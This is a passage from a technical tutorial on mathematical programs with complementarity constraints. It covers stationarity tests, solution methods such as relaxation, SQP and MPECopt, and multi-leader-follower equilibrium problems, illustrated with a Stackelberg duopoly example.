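B-stationarity excludes all of these points. To test it, one linearises everything at the candidate point except the choice within each biactive pair. The result is a linear program with complementarity constraints, in which the unknown is a direction d:

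- minimise ∇F · d
- subject to ∇c · d = 0, and ∇h · d ≥ 0 for every active inequality
- with ∇Gᵢ · d = 0 where only Gᵢ is zero, and ∇Hᵢ · d = 0 where only Hᵢ is zero
- with 0 ≤ ∇Gᵢ · d ⊥ ∇Hᵢ · d ≥ 0 for every biactive pair
- and every entry of d between −1 and 1.

The last line keeps the minimum finite, and any other positive limit would also work. The direction d = 0 is always allowed, so the minimum is never positive. If the minimum is zero, the point is B-stationary.

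At the duopoly's kink, writing d = (d1, d2, dν) for the changes in q1, q2 and ν, the problem is to minimise 1.5d1 + 5d2 subject to d1 + 2d2 + dν = 0 and 0 ≤ −d2 ⊥ dν ≥ 0. The complementarity condition leaves two cases:

| Branch | Best direction (d1, d2, dν) | Change in firm 1's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 2 stays at capacity, d2 = 0 | (−1, 0, 1) | −1.5 |
| ν stays at zero, dν = 0 | (1, −0.5, 0) | −1 |

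Either branch alone shows that the kink is not B-stationary. In general, either side of a biactive pair can be the one that stays zero, so k biactive pairs give 2ᵏ branches, each an ordinary linear program. Twenty pairs give more than a million branches. If k = 0, a single linear program is enough to test B-stationarity. This is the case at (4.25, 3.5) and (6, 3) when firm 2's capacity is 3.5, and the minimum is zero at both.

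B-stationarity is easier to disprove than to prove, because one branch with an improving direction is enough to reject a point, while accepting it may require checking every branch. Kirches notes that deciding whether a point is B-stationary is in the complexity class co-NP, in which every "no" answer has a proof that one can check quickly.

There are several ways to avoid checking all the branches:

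- **MPCC-LICQ holds.** Nurkanović (2026), in *Local Convergence Results for Sequential Quadratic Programming with Complementarity Constraints*, explains that at a B-stationary point, the same unique multipliers then work for every branch. One can therefore compute the multipliers once and look at their signs.
- **The point is S-stationary.** Nurkanović and Leyffer write the choice of branch as variables that must be 0 or 1. They prove that if MPCC-MFCQ also holds, allowing these variables to take any value in between still gives a minimum of zero, so one linear program is enough.
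- **The point is not S-stationary.** Wang and Biegler prove that under MPCC-GCQ, B-stationarity is equivalent to every branch having KKT multipliers that also satisfy the sign rule for M-stationarity. They use this to make the check cheaper. If both multipliers on a pair are nonnegative, for example, they cover both choices for that pair.

Kirches's problem needs different multipliers for its two branches. The multipliers on x₁ and x₂ can be −2 and 0 if x₁ stays at zero, and 0 and −2 if x₂ stays at zero. The minimum is therefore B-stationary and M-stationary, but not S-stationary.

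If MPCC-GCQ fails, the linear test can find an improvement that does not exist. Nurkanović and Leyffer give the example of minimising −2x₁ + x₂ subject to x₂ ≥ x₁² and 0 ≤ x₁ ⊥ x₂ ≥ 0. Every feasible point has x₁ = 0, so the minimum is at (0, 0). But the linearised form of x₂ ≥ x₁² there is d₂ ≥ 0, which allows x₁ to increase, so the test wrongly finds an improvement. Some authors call a point B-stationary only if it passes the linear test. *New stationarity conditions between strong and M-stationarity for mathematical programs* (2021) calls such points "linearized B-stationary" to avoid confusion. The two meanings coincide when the constraints are affine. For such problems, *Randomized Branch Methods with Inexact Subproblems for Bouligand Stationarity* (2026) proves that a point is B-stationary exactly when the linear test finds no improvement on any branch.

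In practice, the user must also decide when a pair counts as biactive. Suppose firm 2's capacity is 3.001 and the solver returns (6, 3). Spare capacity is 0.001, so no pair is exactly biactive and the point passes the test. The point is a local solution, but if firm 1 cuts its output by slightly more than 0.002, firm 2 reaches capacity and further cuts raise firm 1's profit by about 3 per unit. Treating the capacity pair as biactive reveals this opportunity.

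### The second-order condition

A B-stationary point need not be a local minimum. Suppose the objective is to minimize u − v² subject to 0 ≤ u ⊥ v ≥ 0. At (0, 0) the multipliers on u and v are 1 and 0, so the point is S-stationary and therefore B-stationary. But increasing v lowers the objective, because the slope in that direction is zero and the curvature is negative. If the objective is u + v² instead, the multipliers are the same and (0, 0) is a minimum.

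The second-order test looks at the directions that the linear program allows and that leave the cost unchanged to first order, ∇F · d = 0. At an S-stationary point, if

d · ∇²L d > 0

for every such nonzero d, the point is a strict local minimum. Conversely, at any local minimum where MPCC-LICQ holds, d · ∇²L d is never negative for these directions. If both multipliers on a biactive pair are positive, both sides of the pair must stay zero in these directions, so the pair adds no extra branches to the test. If the point is B-stationary but not S-stationary, one tests each branch with its own multipliers.

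L contains the follower's first-order conditions, so ∇²L generally includes third derivatives of the follower's cost. If the constraints are affine, only the second derivatives of the leader's cost remain, as *Optimization Workshop Notes for Mathematical Programming with Equilibrium Constraints (MPECs)* points out. In the duopoly, the matrix of these derivatives for q1 and q2 has rows (2, 1) and (1, 0), and one of its eigenvalues is negative. It is positive in the directions that matter:

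| Point | Direction (d1, d2) | ∇F · d | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4.25, 3.5) | (1, 0) | 0 | 2 |
| (6, 3) | (2, −1) | 0 | 4 |

Both points are therefore strict local minima of firm 1's cost. Kirches explains that if the leader's cost is convex and all the constraints are affine, every S-stationary point is a local minimum, so the curvature test is unnecessary.

The second-order test can also show that an MPCC solution solves the original game, which the first-order tests cannot do. In Dempe and Dutta's example with y = 1 − |x|, the false local solution at x = 0 with μ = (0, 1) is S-stationary but fails the strict second-order test, because changing the follower's multipliers does not change the leader's cost. The *Workshop Notes* remark that a strict local minimum often requires the follower's multipliers to be locally unique. If the follower's problem is convex, the valid multiplier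 vectors form a convex set, so a locally unique vector is the only one. Dempe and Dutta's condition on all multiplier vectors then involves just that vector. A point that passes the strict test is therefore a local Stackelberg equilibrium if the follower's problem is convex and satisfies Slater's condition. A point that fails the test may still be an equilibrium. If the leader in Dempe and Dutta's example minimises x/2 − y, the true solution has many multiplier vectors and fails the test.

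## Solving programs with complementarity constraints

Methods for solving an MPCC follow two broad strategies. Some relax the complementarity conditions and gradually tighten them. Others choose which expression in each complementary pair is zero and solve the ordinary optimization problem that remains. The two strategies guarantee different kinds of stationary point.

| Method | What it guarantees | Main assumptions |
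|---|---|---|
| Relaxing or penalising the product | C-stationary limit | MPCC-LICQ |
| Sequential quadratic programming | Fast convergence to an S-stationary point | A nearby start, and linearised constraints that do not contradict each other |
| Active sets chosen by multiplier signs | B-stationary point | MPCC-LICQ |
| Active sets chosen by linear programs (MPECopt) | B-stationary point | MPCC-MFCQ |
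| Mixed-integer reformulation | Global solution of the MPCC | Valid bounds, and a global solution on every branch |

### Relaxing the product

In 2001 Stefan Scholtes proposed replacing each condition GH ≤ 0 by GH ≤ τ, for a small positive τ. The relaxed problem usually satisfies MFCQ, so an ordinary solver can handle it. The procedure is:

1. Start with a fairly large τ, such as 1.
2. Solve the relaxed problem.
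3. Divide τ by 10 and solve again, starting from the last solution.
4. Stop when the products are small enough, for example below 10⁻⁸.

To run this on the duopoly, let s = 3.5 − q2 be firm 2's spare capacity. Firm 2's first-order condition gives q1 = 5 + 2s − ν, so firm 1's profit is

17.5 + 2s + 1.5ν − 2s² − ν² + 3sν.

Firm 1 maximises this subject to s ≥ 0, ν ≥ 0 and sν ≤ τ. The last constraint is active at every stationary point, and the first-order conditions reduce to

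2s − 4s² = 1.5ν − 2ν² and sν = τ.

| τ | Stationary points (q1, q2) |
|---|---|
| 1 | (5.46, 2.67) |
| 0.1 | (4.85, 3.31) |
| 0.01 | (4.295, 3.486), (5.062, 3.412), (5.948, 3.016) |
| 0.0001 | (4.2504, 3.4999), (5.006, 3.491), (5.9995, 3.0002) |

When τ is above about 0.07, there is only one stationary point. Following it as τ decreases leads to (4.25, 3.5), the better of the two local solutions. A solver that starts with τ = 0.01 and plenty of spare capacity will normally converge to (6, 3) instead.

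The middle point in the last two rows is one of a family that converges to the kink at (5, 3.5), where firm 1's profit has a local minimum. For small s and ν, the first-order condition is roughly 2s = 1.5ν, so s ≈ 0.87√τ and ν ≈ 1.15√τ. These points minimise firm 1's profit along the curve sν = τ. A solver that checks curvature will usually move away from them, but a Newton method that solves only the first-order conditions can converge to them from nearby.

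This family also shows why the limit is C-stationary. If ξ is the multiplier on sν ≤ τ, then −ξν and −ξs act as the multipliers on s and ν in the relaxed problem. They tend to −2 and −1.5, the values already found at the kink. In general, both multipliers of a pair are zero or negative when the product constraint is active, and zero or positive when it is inactive. The product of the two multipliers is therefore never negative, as C-stationarity requires.

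Biactive pairs also limit the accuracy, because both sides can be as large as √τ, which is 10⁻⁴ when τ = 10⁻⁸. Pozharskiy, Pacaud and colleagues (2026), in *CCOpt*, consider products much below 10⁻⁸ impractical in double-precision arithmetic. They also cite a result that replacing the complementarity conditions with smoothed equations gives errors of order τ^(1/4), which is worse than √τ.

Their solver, CCOpt, is an interior-point method that reduces τ together with its barrier parameter, so it can reach the solution in a single run instead of solving a long sequence of problems. They report that CCOpt is often ten times faster than other methods, including commercial solvers.

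### Penalising the product

Instead of limiting the product, one can add ρ·GH to the leader's cost, keep G ≥ 0 and H ≥ 0, and raise ρ until the product vanishes. In the duopoly:

- **ρ = 5.** The only solution is (5, 3.25), where the product sν is 0.125.
- **ρ between 5.67 and 6.** The only solution is (4.25, 3.5), and it is exact.
- **ρ above 6.** Both (4.25, 3.5) and (6, 3) are exact local solutions. A third stationary point appears, which tends to the kink as ρ grows. Its q1 is 5.12 for ρ = 10 and 5.01 for ρ = 100.

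The threshold of 5.67 is the smallest multiplier that the product constraint can have at (4.25, 3.5). If a solution has no such multiplier, no finite penalty is exact. In Kirches's three-variable problem, for example, the penalised solution has x₁ = x₂ = 1/ρ, which approaches zero as ρ grows but never reaches it.

Leyffer shows that relaxation and penalisation are closely related, because the penalty weight acts as the multiplier on the relaxed product. The convergence proofs for one method therefore also apply to the other. In the duopoly, relaxing with τ = 0.125 gives the same point as penalising with ρ = 5. Leyffer also shows that the limit of the penalty method is S-stationary if ρ times each side of every biactive pair tends to zero. At the duopoly's kink, these quantities tend to 1.5 and 2 instead.

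If ρ is too small, the penalised problem may have no solution because its objective can decrease without bound. If ρ is very large initially, the penalty dominates the leader's objective and the solver may settle on a poor branch. A common compromise is to start with a moderate ρ and multiply it by 10 whenever the complementarity products stop shrinking.

### Sequential quadratic programming

The most direct approach is to give the solver the nonlinear program with constraints G ≥ 0, H ≥ 0 and GH ≤ 0, despite its unbounded multipliers. Sequential quadratic programming (SQP) handles this program better than expected. At each step, it replaces the objective with a quadratic model and the constraints with linear approximations, then solves the resulting problem.

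When one side of a pair is already zero and the other is positive, the linearised constraints keep the first side at zero, so SQP stays on that branch and behaves as it would on an ordinary problem. The starting branch therefore determines which solution it finds. In the duopoly, SQP takes one step to reach (4.25, 3.5) from q1 = 3, where firm 2 is at capacity, or (6, 3) from q1 = 7, where firm 2 has spare capacity.

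If both sides of a complementarity constraint are positive at the start, SQP may never settle on a branch. Leyffer gives the example of minimising (x − 1)² + (y − 1)² subject to 0 ≤ x ⊥ y ≥ 0. From (1, 1), SQP goes to (1/2, 1/2), then to (1/4, 1/4), and so on towards (0, 0), while the multipliers grow without limit. The objective is 2 at (0, 0), but 1 at the true solutions, (1, 0) and (0, 1).

The linearised constraints can also contradict each other. Leyffer recommends allowing the linearised product to exceed zero by 0.1 times the square of the current product, and reports that this works well in practice. However, it fails at the point (0.1, 0.9) in the earlier example with y² ≥ 1. There it raises the upper limit on y from 0.9 to only 0.908, but the other linearised constraint requires y to be at least 1.006.

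It also helps to give a complicated expression its own slack variable. If a condition involves x² − x, the model should define s = x² − x and use s in the product. In one of Leyffer's examples, adding the slack variable stops SQP from converging to points that are not stationary at all.

These methods changed how researchers approached MPCCs. In *Solving mathematical programs with complementarity constraints as nonlinear programs*, Fletcher and Leyffer (2004) ran general nonlinear solvers on MacMPEC, a large public collection of MPCC test problems. SQP solvers were faster and more reliable than the interior-point solvers of the time, and all the general solvers compared very well with specialised MPCC solvers on published tests. Their own solver is still publicly available through NEOS Server's *NEOS Interfaces to filterMPEC*.

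In 2016 Leyffer still preferred SQP, and considered relaxation less effective because it solves a sequence of nonlinear programs instead of one. More recent evidence favours relaxation. *Solving mathematical programs with complementarity constraints by disjunctive regularizations* cites a 2024 comparison in which Scholtes's relaxation with IPOPT, an open-source interior-point solver, was the most successful combination. The older result came from many small problems and earlier interior-point software, so it is weak evidence about which method to use on a large problem today.

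### Choosing a branch

Active-set methods fix one side of each complementarity pair at zero and solve the resulting branch problem, which is an ordinary nonlinear program. They then check whether switching some pairs would lower the leader's objective value.

Suppose firm 2's capacity is 2.5 and the method starts on the branch where ν = 0. Firm 1's best choice on this branch is the kink at (7, 2.5), with a profit of 17.5. The multiplier on ν is negative at the kink, so the method switches to the branch where firm 2 is at capacity. The solution there is (4.75, 2.5), where firm 1's profit is about 22.56 and no pair is biactive.

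Reading the multipliers this way is reliable only if MPCC-LICQ holds. The alternative is to solve the linear program with complementarity constraints that tests B-stationarity. If it finds an improving direction, that direction also shows which side of each pair should be zero next.

*Sequential Linearization Method for Bound-Constrained Mathematical Programs with Complementarity Constraints* (Kirches, Larson and colleagues, 2020) develops a method for problems with only bounds and complementarity constraints. The method repeatedly solves a linear program with these constraints, which takes time proportional to the program's size. General constraints would make each linear program a combinatorial problem, so solving it repeatedly could be slow.

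### MPECopt

Nurkanović and Leyffer's open-source method, MPECopt, limits this work by using relaxation to get close to a solution and linear programs to choose branches. It first appeared in 2025, and they revised the paper in July 2026.

**Phase I** finds a feasible point:

1. Solve the relaxed problem, starting with τ = 1.
2. If the smaller side of every pair is below 0.1, build the linear program with complementarity constraints at this point. Allow each variable to change by at most 0.1.
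3. Use any feasible point of the linear program to decide which side of each pair is zero, and solve that branch.
4. If step 2 or 3 fails, divide τ by 10 and repeat.

**Phase II** improves the point until it is B-stationary:

1. Solve the linear program at the current point, allowing only small changes, initially 0.001.
2. If there is no improving direction, stop, because the point is B-stationary.
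3. Otherwise, use the direction to choose a new branch, and solve it.
4. Move to the new solution if the leader's cost is lower. If it is not, reduce the permitted change by a factor of 10 and try again.

The method uses the linear program only to select branches. It never takes the linear program's step directly, because with curved constraints that step could lead to an infeasible point.

In the duopoly, the smaller side of the capacity pair at the relaxed solution falls from 0.83 at τ = 1 to 0.19 and then 0.014, so MPECopt can build the linear program at τ = 0.01. Only spare capacity can reach zero within the permitted change, so MPECopt solves the branch with firm 2 at capacity and obtains (4.25, 3.5). In Phase II, solving a single linear program confirms that this point is B-stationary.

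If Phase I had led to (6, 3), Phase II would have accepted that point too, because it is a local solution. Allowing each variable to change by more than 1 can help, because the linear program at (6, 3) then reaches the other branch, where firm 1 earns slightly more. Nurkanović and Leyffer note that larger changes often speed up convergence but are not needed for it, and that they can also produce candidate branches that turn out to be worse.

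They prove that, under MPCC-MFCQ and some assumptions about the nonlinear solver, there are three possible outcomes. Phase I may fail to find a feasible point, in which case it returns a point where the constraint violation is stationary. Otherwise, the method reaches a B-stationary point after finitely many steps, or produces an infinite sequence that approaches one. The infinite sequence cannot occur if the stationary points of every branch are isolated. They also prove that the linear program has to be solved to optimality only for the final certificate. Before that, any feasible point is enough in Phase I, and any improving direction is enough in Phase II.

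They tested MPECopt on 191 problems from MacMPEC and on 75 larger problems they generated. These larger problems have up to 10,000 variables and 4,000 complementarity constraints, and are designed to violate MPCC-LICQ. All the methods used IPOPT to solve their nonlinear programs, including the mixed-integer method, which ran in the branch-and-bound solver Bonmin. The table gives the share of problems solved, which means reaching a B-stationary point on MacMPEC and a stationary point on the generated problems.

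| Method | MacMPEC | Generated problems |
|---|---|---|
| MPECopt with relaxation in Phase I | 94% | 96% |
| Relaxation alone | 93% | 95% |
| MPECopt with a penalty in Phase I | 92% | 95% |
| Penalty alone | 92% | 95% |
| Plain nonlinear program | 90% | 16% |
| Mixed-integer nonlinear program | 73% | Not tested |

The gap between MPECopt and relaxation alone is two problems on MacMPEC and about one on the generated set, so the results do not show that MPECopt is much more reliable. Its clearer advantages are the certificate and speed. MPECopt was faster than relaxation alone on both sets because the linear program often identifies a good branch while τ is still moderate, which saves several nonlinear solves. The penalty method was the fastest on MacMPEC, and the MPECopt variants were the fastest on the generated problems. The times for the other methods do not include checking B-stationarity.

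MPECopt needed to solve surprisingly few linear programs, between one and six on each MacMPEC problem and often just two. With early stopping, it never needed to branch on these problems.

The plain nonlinear program did well on MacMPEC but very badly on the generated problems, where it usually reached the 45-minute time limit. More than two-thirds of the MacMPEC solutions have no biactive pair, so success on MacMPEC is weak evidence that a method can handle difficult problems.

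Nurkanović and Leyffer also noticed that relaxation and penalty methods usually ended at B-stationary points, even when those points were not S-stationary. Existing theory guarantees much less and does not explain this. The duopoly example suggests part of the reason, since a solver that seeks a minimum of the relaxed problem tends to avoid the points that lead to the kink.

CCOpt can use MPECopt to refine its results. Pozharskiy and colleagues tried this on a power-network problem with 42,960 variables and 2,220 complementarity constraints. Relaxation took 13.3 seconds to reach a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, and MPECopt took another 17.2 seconds to satisfy the complementarity conditions exactly and certify B-stationarity. When relaxation stopped at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the two stages took 6.1 and 23.3 seconds. Mixed-integer solvers did not find even a feasible point of the first linear program in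 those 23.3 seconds.

### Mixed-integer reformulation

All the methods so far look for local solutions. To find the global solution of an MPCC, one can represent each choice of branch by a variable δ that must be 0 or 1, as NashOpt does for Nash games. In the duopoly, the capacity condition becomes

3.5 − q2 ≤ 3.5(1 − δ) and ν ≤ Mδ.

If δ = 1, firm 2 is at capacity, and if δ = 0, ν is zero. A branch-and-bound solver compares the branches and discards groups of them once it proves that none contains a better solution. For a linear or convex quadratic leader's problem with linear followers, the result is the global solution if the bounds are valid.

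Firm 2 cannot have more than 3.5 units of spare capacity, so the bound on spare capacity is easy to choose. The bound M on the multiplier is harder, and if M is too small, the solver can return a wrong answer without warning. With M = 0.4, firm 1 must produce at least 4.6 when firm 2 is at capacity, and earns at most 17.94. The solver therefore returns (6, 3), with a profit of 18, as the global solution, although firm 1 could earn 18.06 at (4.25, 3.5).

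Two common checks miss this mistake. One is to see whether the multiplier ν has reached its bound, but at (6, 3) it is zero, far below 0.4. The other is to raise M and solve again, but raising it from 0.3 to 0.4, or from 0.4 to 0.45, gives the same answer.

A very large M causes a different problem, because solvers accept values of δ that are only approximately 0 or 1. If M is 1,000,000 and the solver accepts δ = 0.000001 as zero, ν can be 1 even though firm 2 has spare capacity. Firm 1 could then appear to earn about 21.1 by producing 6.5 while firm 2 produces 2.25. But firm 2's best response to 6.5 is 2.75, so firm 1 would earn only 17.875. A large M also weakens the bounds used to discard branches, so the solver has to examine more of them.

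In the duopoly, M = 5 is safe because q1 cannot be negative and ν = 5 − q1 when firm 2 is at capacity. For a larger model, the natural way to find a safe value is to maximise each multiplier over all the leader's possible choices. This problem has the same complementarity constraints, so it can be as hard as the original. If the follower's constraints fail MFCQ, the multipliers may be unbounded.

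MPECopt also uses a constant M in its linear programs, but it is safe there because each variable can change only by a limited amount. The current values plus that amount give a valid bound.

One way to avoid M is to declare each pair as a special ordered set of type 1, in which at most one member can be nonzero. The solver then branches by setting one member to zero. In the duopoly, it would start without the complementarity conditions, so firm 1 could choose firm 2's output as well and earn 36. After branching, firm 1 could earn at most 18.06 with firm 2 at capacity and 18 with ν at zero. But the initial bound, 36 here, can be very loose, and the solver may need many branches to tighten it.

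Indicator constraints, which apply only when δ has a given value, are another option. Salazar uses them in *Bilevel Optimization Introduction* for a game where the leader minimises x² + (y − 10)² and the follower minimises (y − x)² subject to y ≥ 0. The modelling language AMPL accepts the complementarity condition directly and converts it to indicator constraints for Gurobi, a commercial mixed-integer solver. Gurobi finds x = y = 5, where the leader's objective is 50. The nonlinear solver Knitro stops at 49.99999992, slightly below the true minimum, because it accepts a product of about 0.00000008 instead of zero.

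The number of branches limits all of these formulations. *Complementarity by Construction* (2026) notes that solution times can become prohibitive because branch-and-bound methods scale combinatorially with the number of 0–1 variables. Nonlinear objectives add to the difficulty. In Nurkanović and Leyffer's tests, the mixed-integer solver solved the most nonlinear programs of any method, but in 39 cases it ended at a feasible point that was not even B-stationary.

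### Starts, scaling and choice of method

**Starting points.** A good first starting point is a plausible choice by the leader, with the follower's computed response and multipliers. SQP and active-set methods then begin on a definite branch, so it is worth repeating the run from leader choices that put the follower on different branches. For relaxation, Pozharskiy and colleagues often get better results by starting both sides of each pair at √(τ/2), which favours neither branch. In the duopoly with τ = 0.01, an uphill search on profit from such a start reaches (6, 3), while following the solution down from τ = 1 reaches (4.25, 3.5), so both approaches are worth trying.

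**Scaling.** Solvers usually test for complementarity by multiplying the two sides of each pair, so units matter. If a model measures output in millions, spare capacity of 50 units is 0.00005, and with a multiplier of 0.0001 the product is below 10⁻⁸. The solver would treat the pair as complementary even though neither side is zero. Choosing units in which typical values are close to 1 reduces this risk. It also helps to check the smaller side of each pair after the run, not just the product.

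**Software settings.** GAMS's *NLPEC* describes a tool that converts an MPCC into ordinary nonlinear programs, using products, smoothed equations or penalties. By default it solves one problem with τ = 0, the plain nonlinear program. With `initmu 1` and `numsolves 4`, it solves five problems, lowering τ from 1 to 0.0001 and starting each solve from the previous solution. The tool writes out the converted model, so users can inspect and change it.

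**Method.** The size of the problem and the kind of answer needed matter most:

- With up to about ten pairs, one can solve every branch separately, since there are at most about a thousand.
- If the global solution matters and the problem is linear or convex quadratic, special ordered sets are a sensible first choice. A constant M is reasonable only when the model supplies a proven bound.
- For a medium-sized nonlinear problem, relaxation with a good interior-point solver is a reliable default, and SQP is worth trying when a good start is available.
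- If many pairs may be biactive, or MPCC-LICQ is likely to fail, MPECopt is the better choice because it does not rely on multiplier signs.
- For very large problems, one can run CCOpt first and use MPECopt to certify the result.

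## Games with several leaders or more than two levels

Suppose firm 3 enters the duopoly and commits to its output at the same time as firm 1. Firm 2 sees both outputs and then responds. Each leader solves an MPCC that contains firm 2's KKT conditions and depends on the other leader's output. The problem of finding a Nash equilibrium among such leaders is called an equilibrium problem with equilibrium constraints, or EPEC. Electricity markets are a common application, with large producers as leaders and smaller producers and the grid operator as followers.

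*Multi-Leader-Follower Games* distinguishes optimistic from pessimistic equilibria by how the leaders expect the followers to break ties. Two optimistic leaders may expect different responses, which cannot both occur. Leyffer and Munson (2005) avoid this problem in *Solving Multi-Leader-Common-Follower Games* by requiring all leaders to expect the same response.

In the three-firm market, the price is 12 minus total output. If firm 2's capacity is 2.5, it produces 2.5 when the leaders' total output is at most 7, and has spare capacity when the total is higher. The leaders' game then has two equilibria:

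| Firm 2 | Output of each leader | Output of firm 2 | Profit of each leader | Profit of firm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At capacity | 3.17 | 2.5 | 10.03 | 7.92 |
| Spare capacity | 4 | 2 | 8 | 4 |

All three firms earn more in the first equilibrium, but in the second neither leader can gain by changing only its own output.

### Why stacking the leaders' conditions is harder

In a Nash game with convex problems, any solution of the stacked KKT conditions is an equilibrium. This fails for leaders because the complementarity constraints make each leader's problem nonconvex. The stacked system is also not square, as Leyffer and Munson point out, because the leaders share the followers' variables but each has its own multipliers on the followers' conditions.

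In the three-firm market, when the leaders' total output is exactly 7, firm 2's spare capacity and its multiplier ν are both zero, so the pair is biactive. This condition fixes the total but not how the leaders divide it. Leader i's multipliers on spare capacity and on ν are qᵢ − 5 and 2.5 − qᵢ. Neither is positive if qᵢ is between 2.5 and 5, so every division in which both leaders produce at least 2.5 is C-stationary for both. At (3.5, 3.5), for example, each leader earns 8.75 and would earn more by either raising or cutting its output slightly. A method that guarantees only C-stationarity could stop at any of these divisions.

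S-stationarity excludes that segment, but it can also hold at infinitely many points. Suppose two towns contribute x1 and x2 to a water supply that needs 1 unit, and the follower's response is the shortage, y = max(0, 1 − x1 − x2). Town i minimises xᵢ/2 + y. Each town's best response is to supply the rest of the unit, so every division (a, 1 − a) is an equilibrium. For each town, both multipliers on the biactive pair are 1/2, so all these points are S-stationary.

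### Leaders solving in turn

In the oldest approach, diagonalisation, each leader repeatedly solves its own MPCC with the other leaders' choices fixed. The Gauss-Seidel version uses each new choice immediately, while the Gauss-Jacobi version updates all leaders at once from the previous round. *A Gauss-Seidel method for solving multi-leader-multi-follower games* (2024) applies the Gauss-Seidel version to the optimistic formulation.

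In the three-firm market, the equilibrium reached depends on firm 3's initial output. If firm 3 initially produces nothing, firm 1 chooses 4.75, firm 3 responds with 3.63, firm 1 cuts back to 4.19, and both outputs approach 4. If firm 3 initially produces 3, firm 1 chooses 3.25, firm 3 responds with 3.13, and both outputs approach 3.17. This second equilibrium is better for all three firms.

When the process stops, the result is an equilibrium if the solver found the global solution of every MPCC. With a local solver, the result may be only a stationary point of each leader's problem. Turn-taking can also cycle, as it can in ordinary Nash games.

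### Solving all the leaders' problems together

Leyffer and Munson instead solve all the leaders' problems at once. They write each leader's complementarity conditions as products, as in the nonlinear-programming form of an MPCC, and stack the resulting KKT conditions. If MPCC-LICQ holds for every leader, every equilibrium satisfies the stacked system. A solution of the system is S-stationary for each leader but need not be an equilibrium. There are three main ways to solve it:

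| Form | What the solver does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Complementarity problem | Solves the stacked conditions directly | S-stationary for every leader, but the Jacobian is singular at biactive points |
| MPCC | Minimises the sum of the multipliers on the products, subject to the stacked conditions | Every local solution is S-stationary for every leader |
| Nonlinear program | Keeps the equations and signs, and minimises the sum of all the complementarity products | S-stationary for every leader if the minimum is zero |

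The nonlinear program avoids the degenerate constraints of the other two forms. It also needs no increasing penalty weight, because an equilibrium problem has no overall objective to trade off against the products.

Leyffer and Munson report that their approach is practical for medium-sized problems, with up to a few hundred variables. Their tests include 30 randomly generated games with two or four leaders, several small academic examples, and a model of the electricity and nitrogen oxide permit markets in the eastern United States. They acknowledge that random games are a poor substitute for realistic ones, but few realistic test problems existed at the time.

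### Requiring the leaders to agree on multipliers

The system becomes smaller if all leaders must have the same multipliers on the followers' conditions. Leyffer and Munson call this price consistency, because the common multipliers act like market prices, as in a variational equilibrium. If the leaders' costs also depend on the followers through a common term, and all leaders share any constraints that link the players, the system is square and standard complementarity solvers can solve it.

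In the simplest case, each leader's cost, apart from the common term, depends only on that leader's own choice. The price-consistent conditions are then the S-stationarity conditions of a single MPCC, which minimises the sum of these individual costs plus the common term, counted once. For the two towns, it minimises x1/2 + x2/2 + y, and every division of the required unit remains a solution. If contributing costs town 2 only 1/4 per unit, the MPCC has one solution, (0, 1), in which town 2 supplies the whole unit. Every division is still an equilibrium of the original game, so price consistency can exclude most equilibria.

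The price-consistent model can also exclude every equilibrium. In one of Leyffer and Munson's examples, player 1 minimises x1² + ax1x2 and player 2 minimises x2² + bx1x2, and both must satisfy x1 + x2 = c. Every point on this line is an equilibrium because neither player can move alone without violating the constraint. With a = 1, b = 3 and c = 1, the players' multipliers are not equal at any point on the line. Leyffer and Munson therefore suggest trying the price-consistent model first and returning to the general forms if it has no solution.

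### A game with no equilibrium

Pang and Fukushima give an example that differs from the game between the two towns only in the second leader's cost. With both choices between 0 and 1 and y = max(0, 1 − x1 − x2) as before,

- leader 1 minimises x1/2 + y
- leader 2 minimises −x2/2 − y.

Leader 1 still wants x1 = 1 − x2. Leader 2 chooses x2 = 0 if x1 is below 1/2 and x2 = 1 if it is above, and is indifferent between the two at 1/2. No pair satisfies both conditions, so there is no equilibrium. If the leaders take turns choosing their best responses, they cycle from (1, 0) to (1, 1), (0, 1), (0, 0) and back to (1, 0). There is no local equilibrium either. At (0, 1), for example, leader 2 gains by lowering x2 slightly.

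The stacked conditions can hide this. On the line x1 + x2 = 1, away from its endpoints, the multipliers on the biactive pair are both 1/2 for leader 1 and both −1/2 for leader 2, so every such point is C-stationary for both leaders. These points can also come close to solving Leyffer and Munson's nonlinear program. If both sides of the pair are 0.000001 and leader 2's multiplier on the product is 500,000, all the equations hold and the products sum to about 0.000001. Many solvers would treat this sum as zero, though the huge multiplier is a sign of trouble.

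In *Quasi-variational inequalities, generalized Nash equilibria, and multi-leader-follower games*, Pang and Fukushima argue that an equilibrium may not exist because each leader's problem is nonconvex. To address this, they replace the leaders' strategy sets with convex ones and solve the resulting generalized Nash game with an iterative penalty method.

Kulkarni and Shanbhag (2012), in *A Shared-Constraint Approach to Multi-leader Multi-follower Games*, keep the nonconvex sets but change the leaders' constraints. Each leader chooses an action and a forecast of the followers' response, and each leader's problem now requires all the leaders' forecasts to be correct. Every equilibrium of the original game is also an equilibrium of the modified one.

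The modified game has an equilibrium whenever the leaders' costs have a potential function that attains a minimum over the shared constraints. Any such minimum is an equilibrium, because if a leader could lower its own cost within the shared constraints, the same move would lower the potential by the same amount. Kulkarni and Shanbhag also show that a local minimum gives a local equilibrium, and that B- and S-stationary points of the potential problem are stationary in the same sense for each leader. One can therefore use an ordinary MPCC solver.

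In Pang and Fukushima's example, the potential is the sum of the two costs, and its minimum is at (0, 1). Leader 2's cost there is −1/2. In the original game, leader 2 could lower it to −1 by switching to x2 = 0. The modified rules forbid this because leader 1 has forecast a shortage of zero, and the switch would create a shortage of 1.

The same rule creates many other equilibria. At (0.2, 0.3) both leaders forecast a shortage of 0.5, so neither can change its contribution without making the other's forecast wrong. Every point with x1 + x2 < 1 is an equilibrium for this reason. In the original game, leader 1 would raise its contribution from 0.2 to 0.7 and lower its cost from 0.6 to 0.35. The existence of an equilibrium in the modified game is therefore weak evidence about how real leaders will behave, unless something prevents them from making their rivals' forecasts wrong.

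Kulkarni and Shanbhag suggest using the modified game either as a model in its own right or to find equilibria of the original. For the second purpose, they give a multiplier test. If a point is S-stationary in the modified game with zero multipliers on the constraints from other leaders' forecasts, it is also S-stationary in the original.

### Penalising wrong forecasts

*A Regularized Nikaido–Isoda Function Approach to Multi-Leader–Follower Games* (Hori, Okuno and Fukuda, 2026) replaces the followers' conditions with a penalty. Each leader again chooses an action and a forecast, but the forecast can be wrong. The leader's cost includes ρ times the followers' regularised gap function, evaluated at the forecast. The result is an ordinary Nash game in which each leader has a fixed set of choices.

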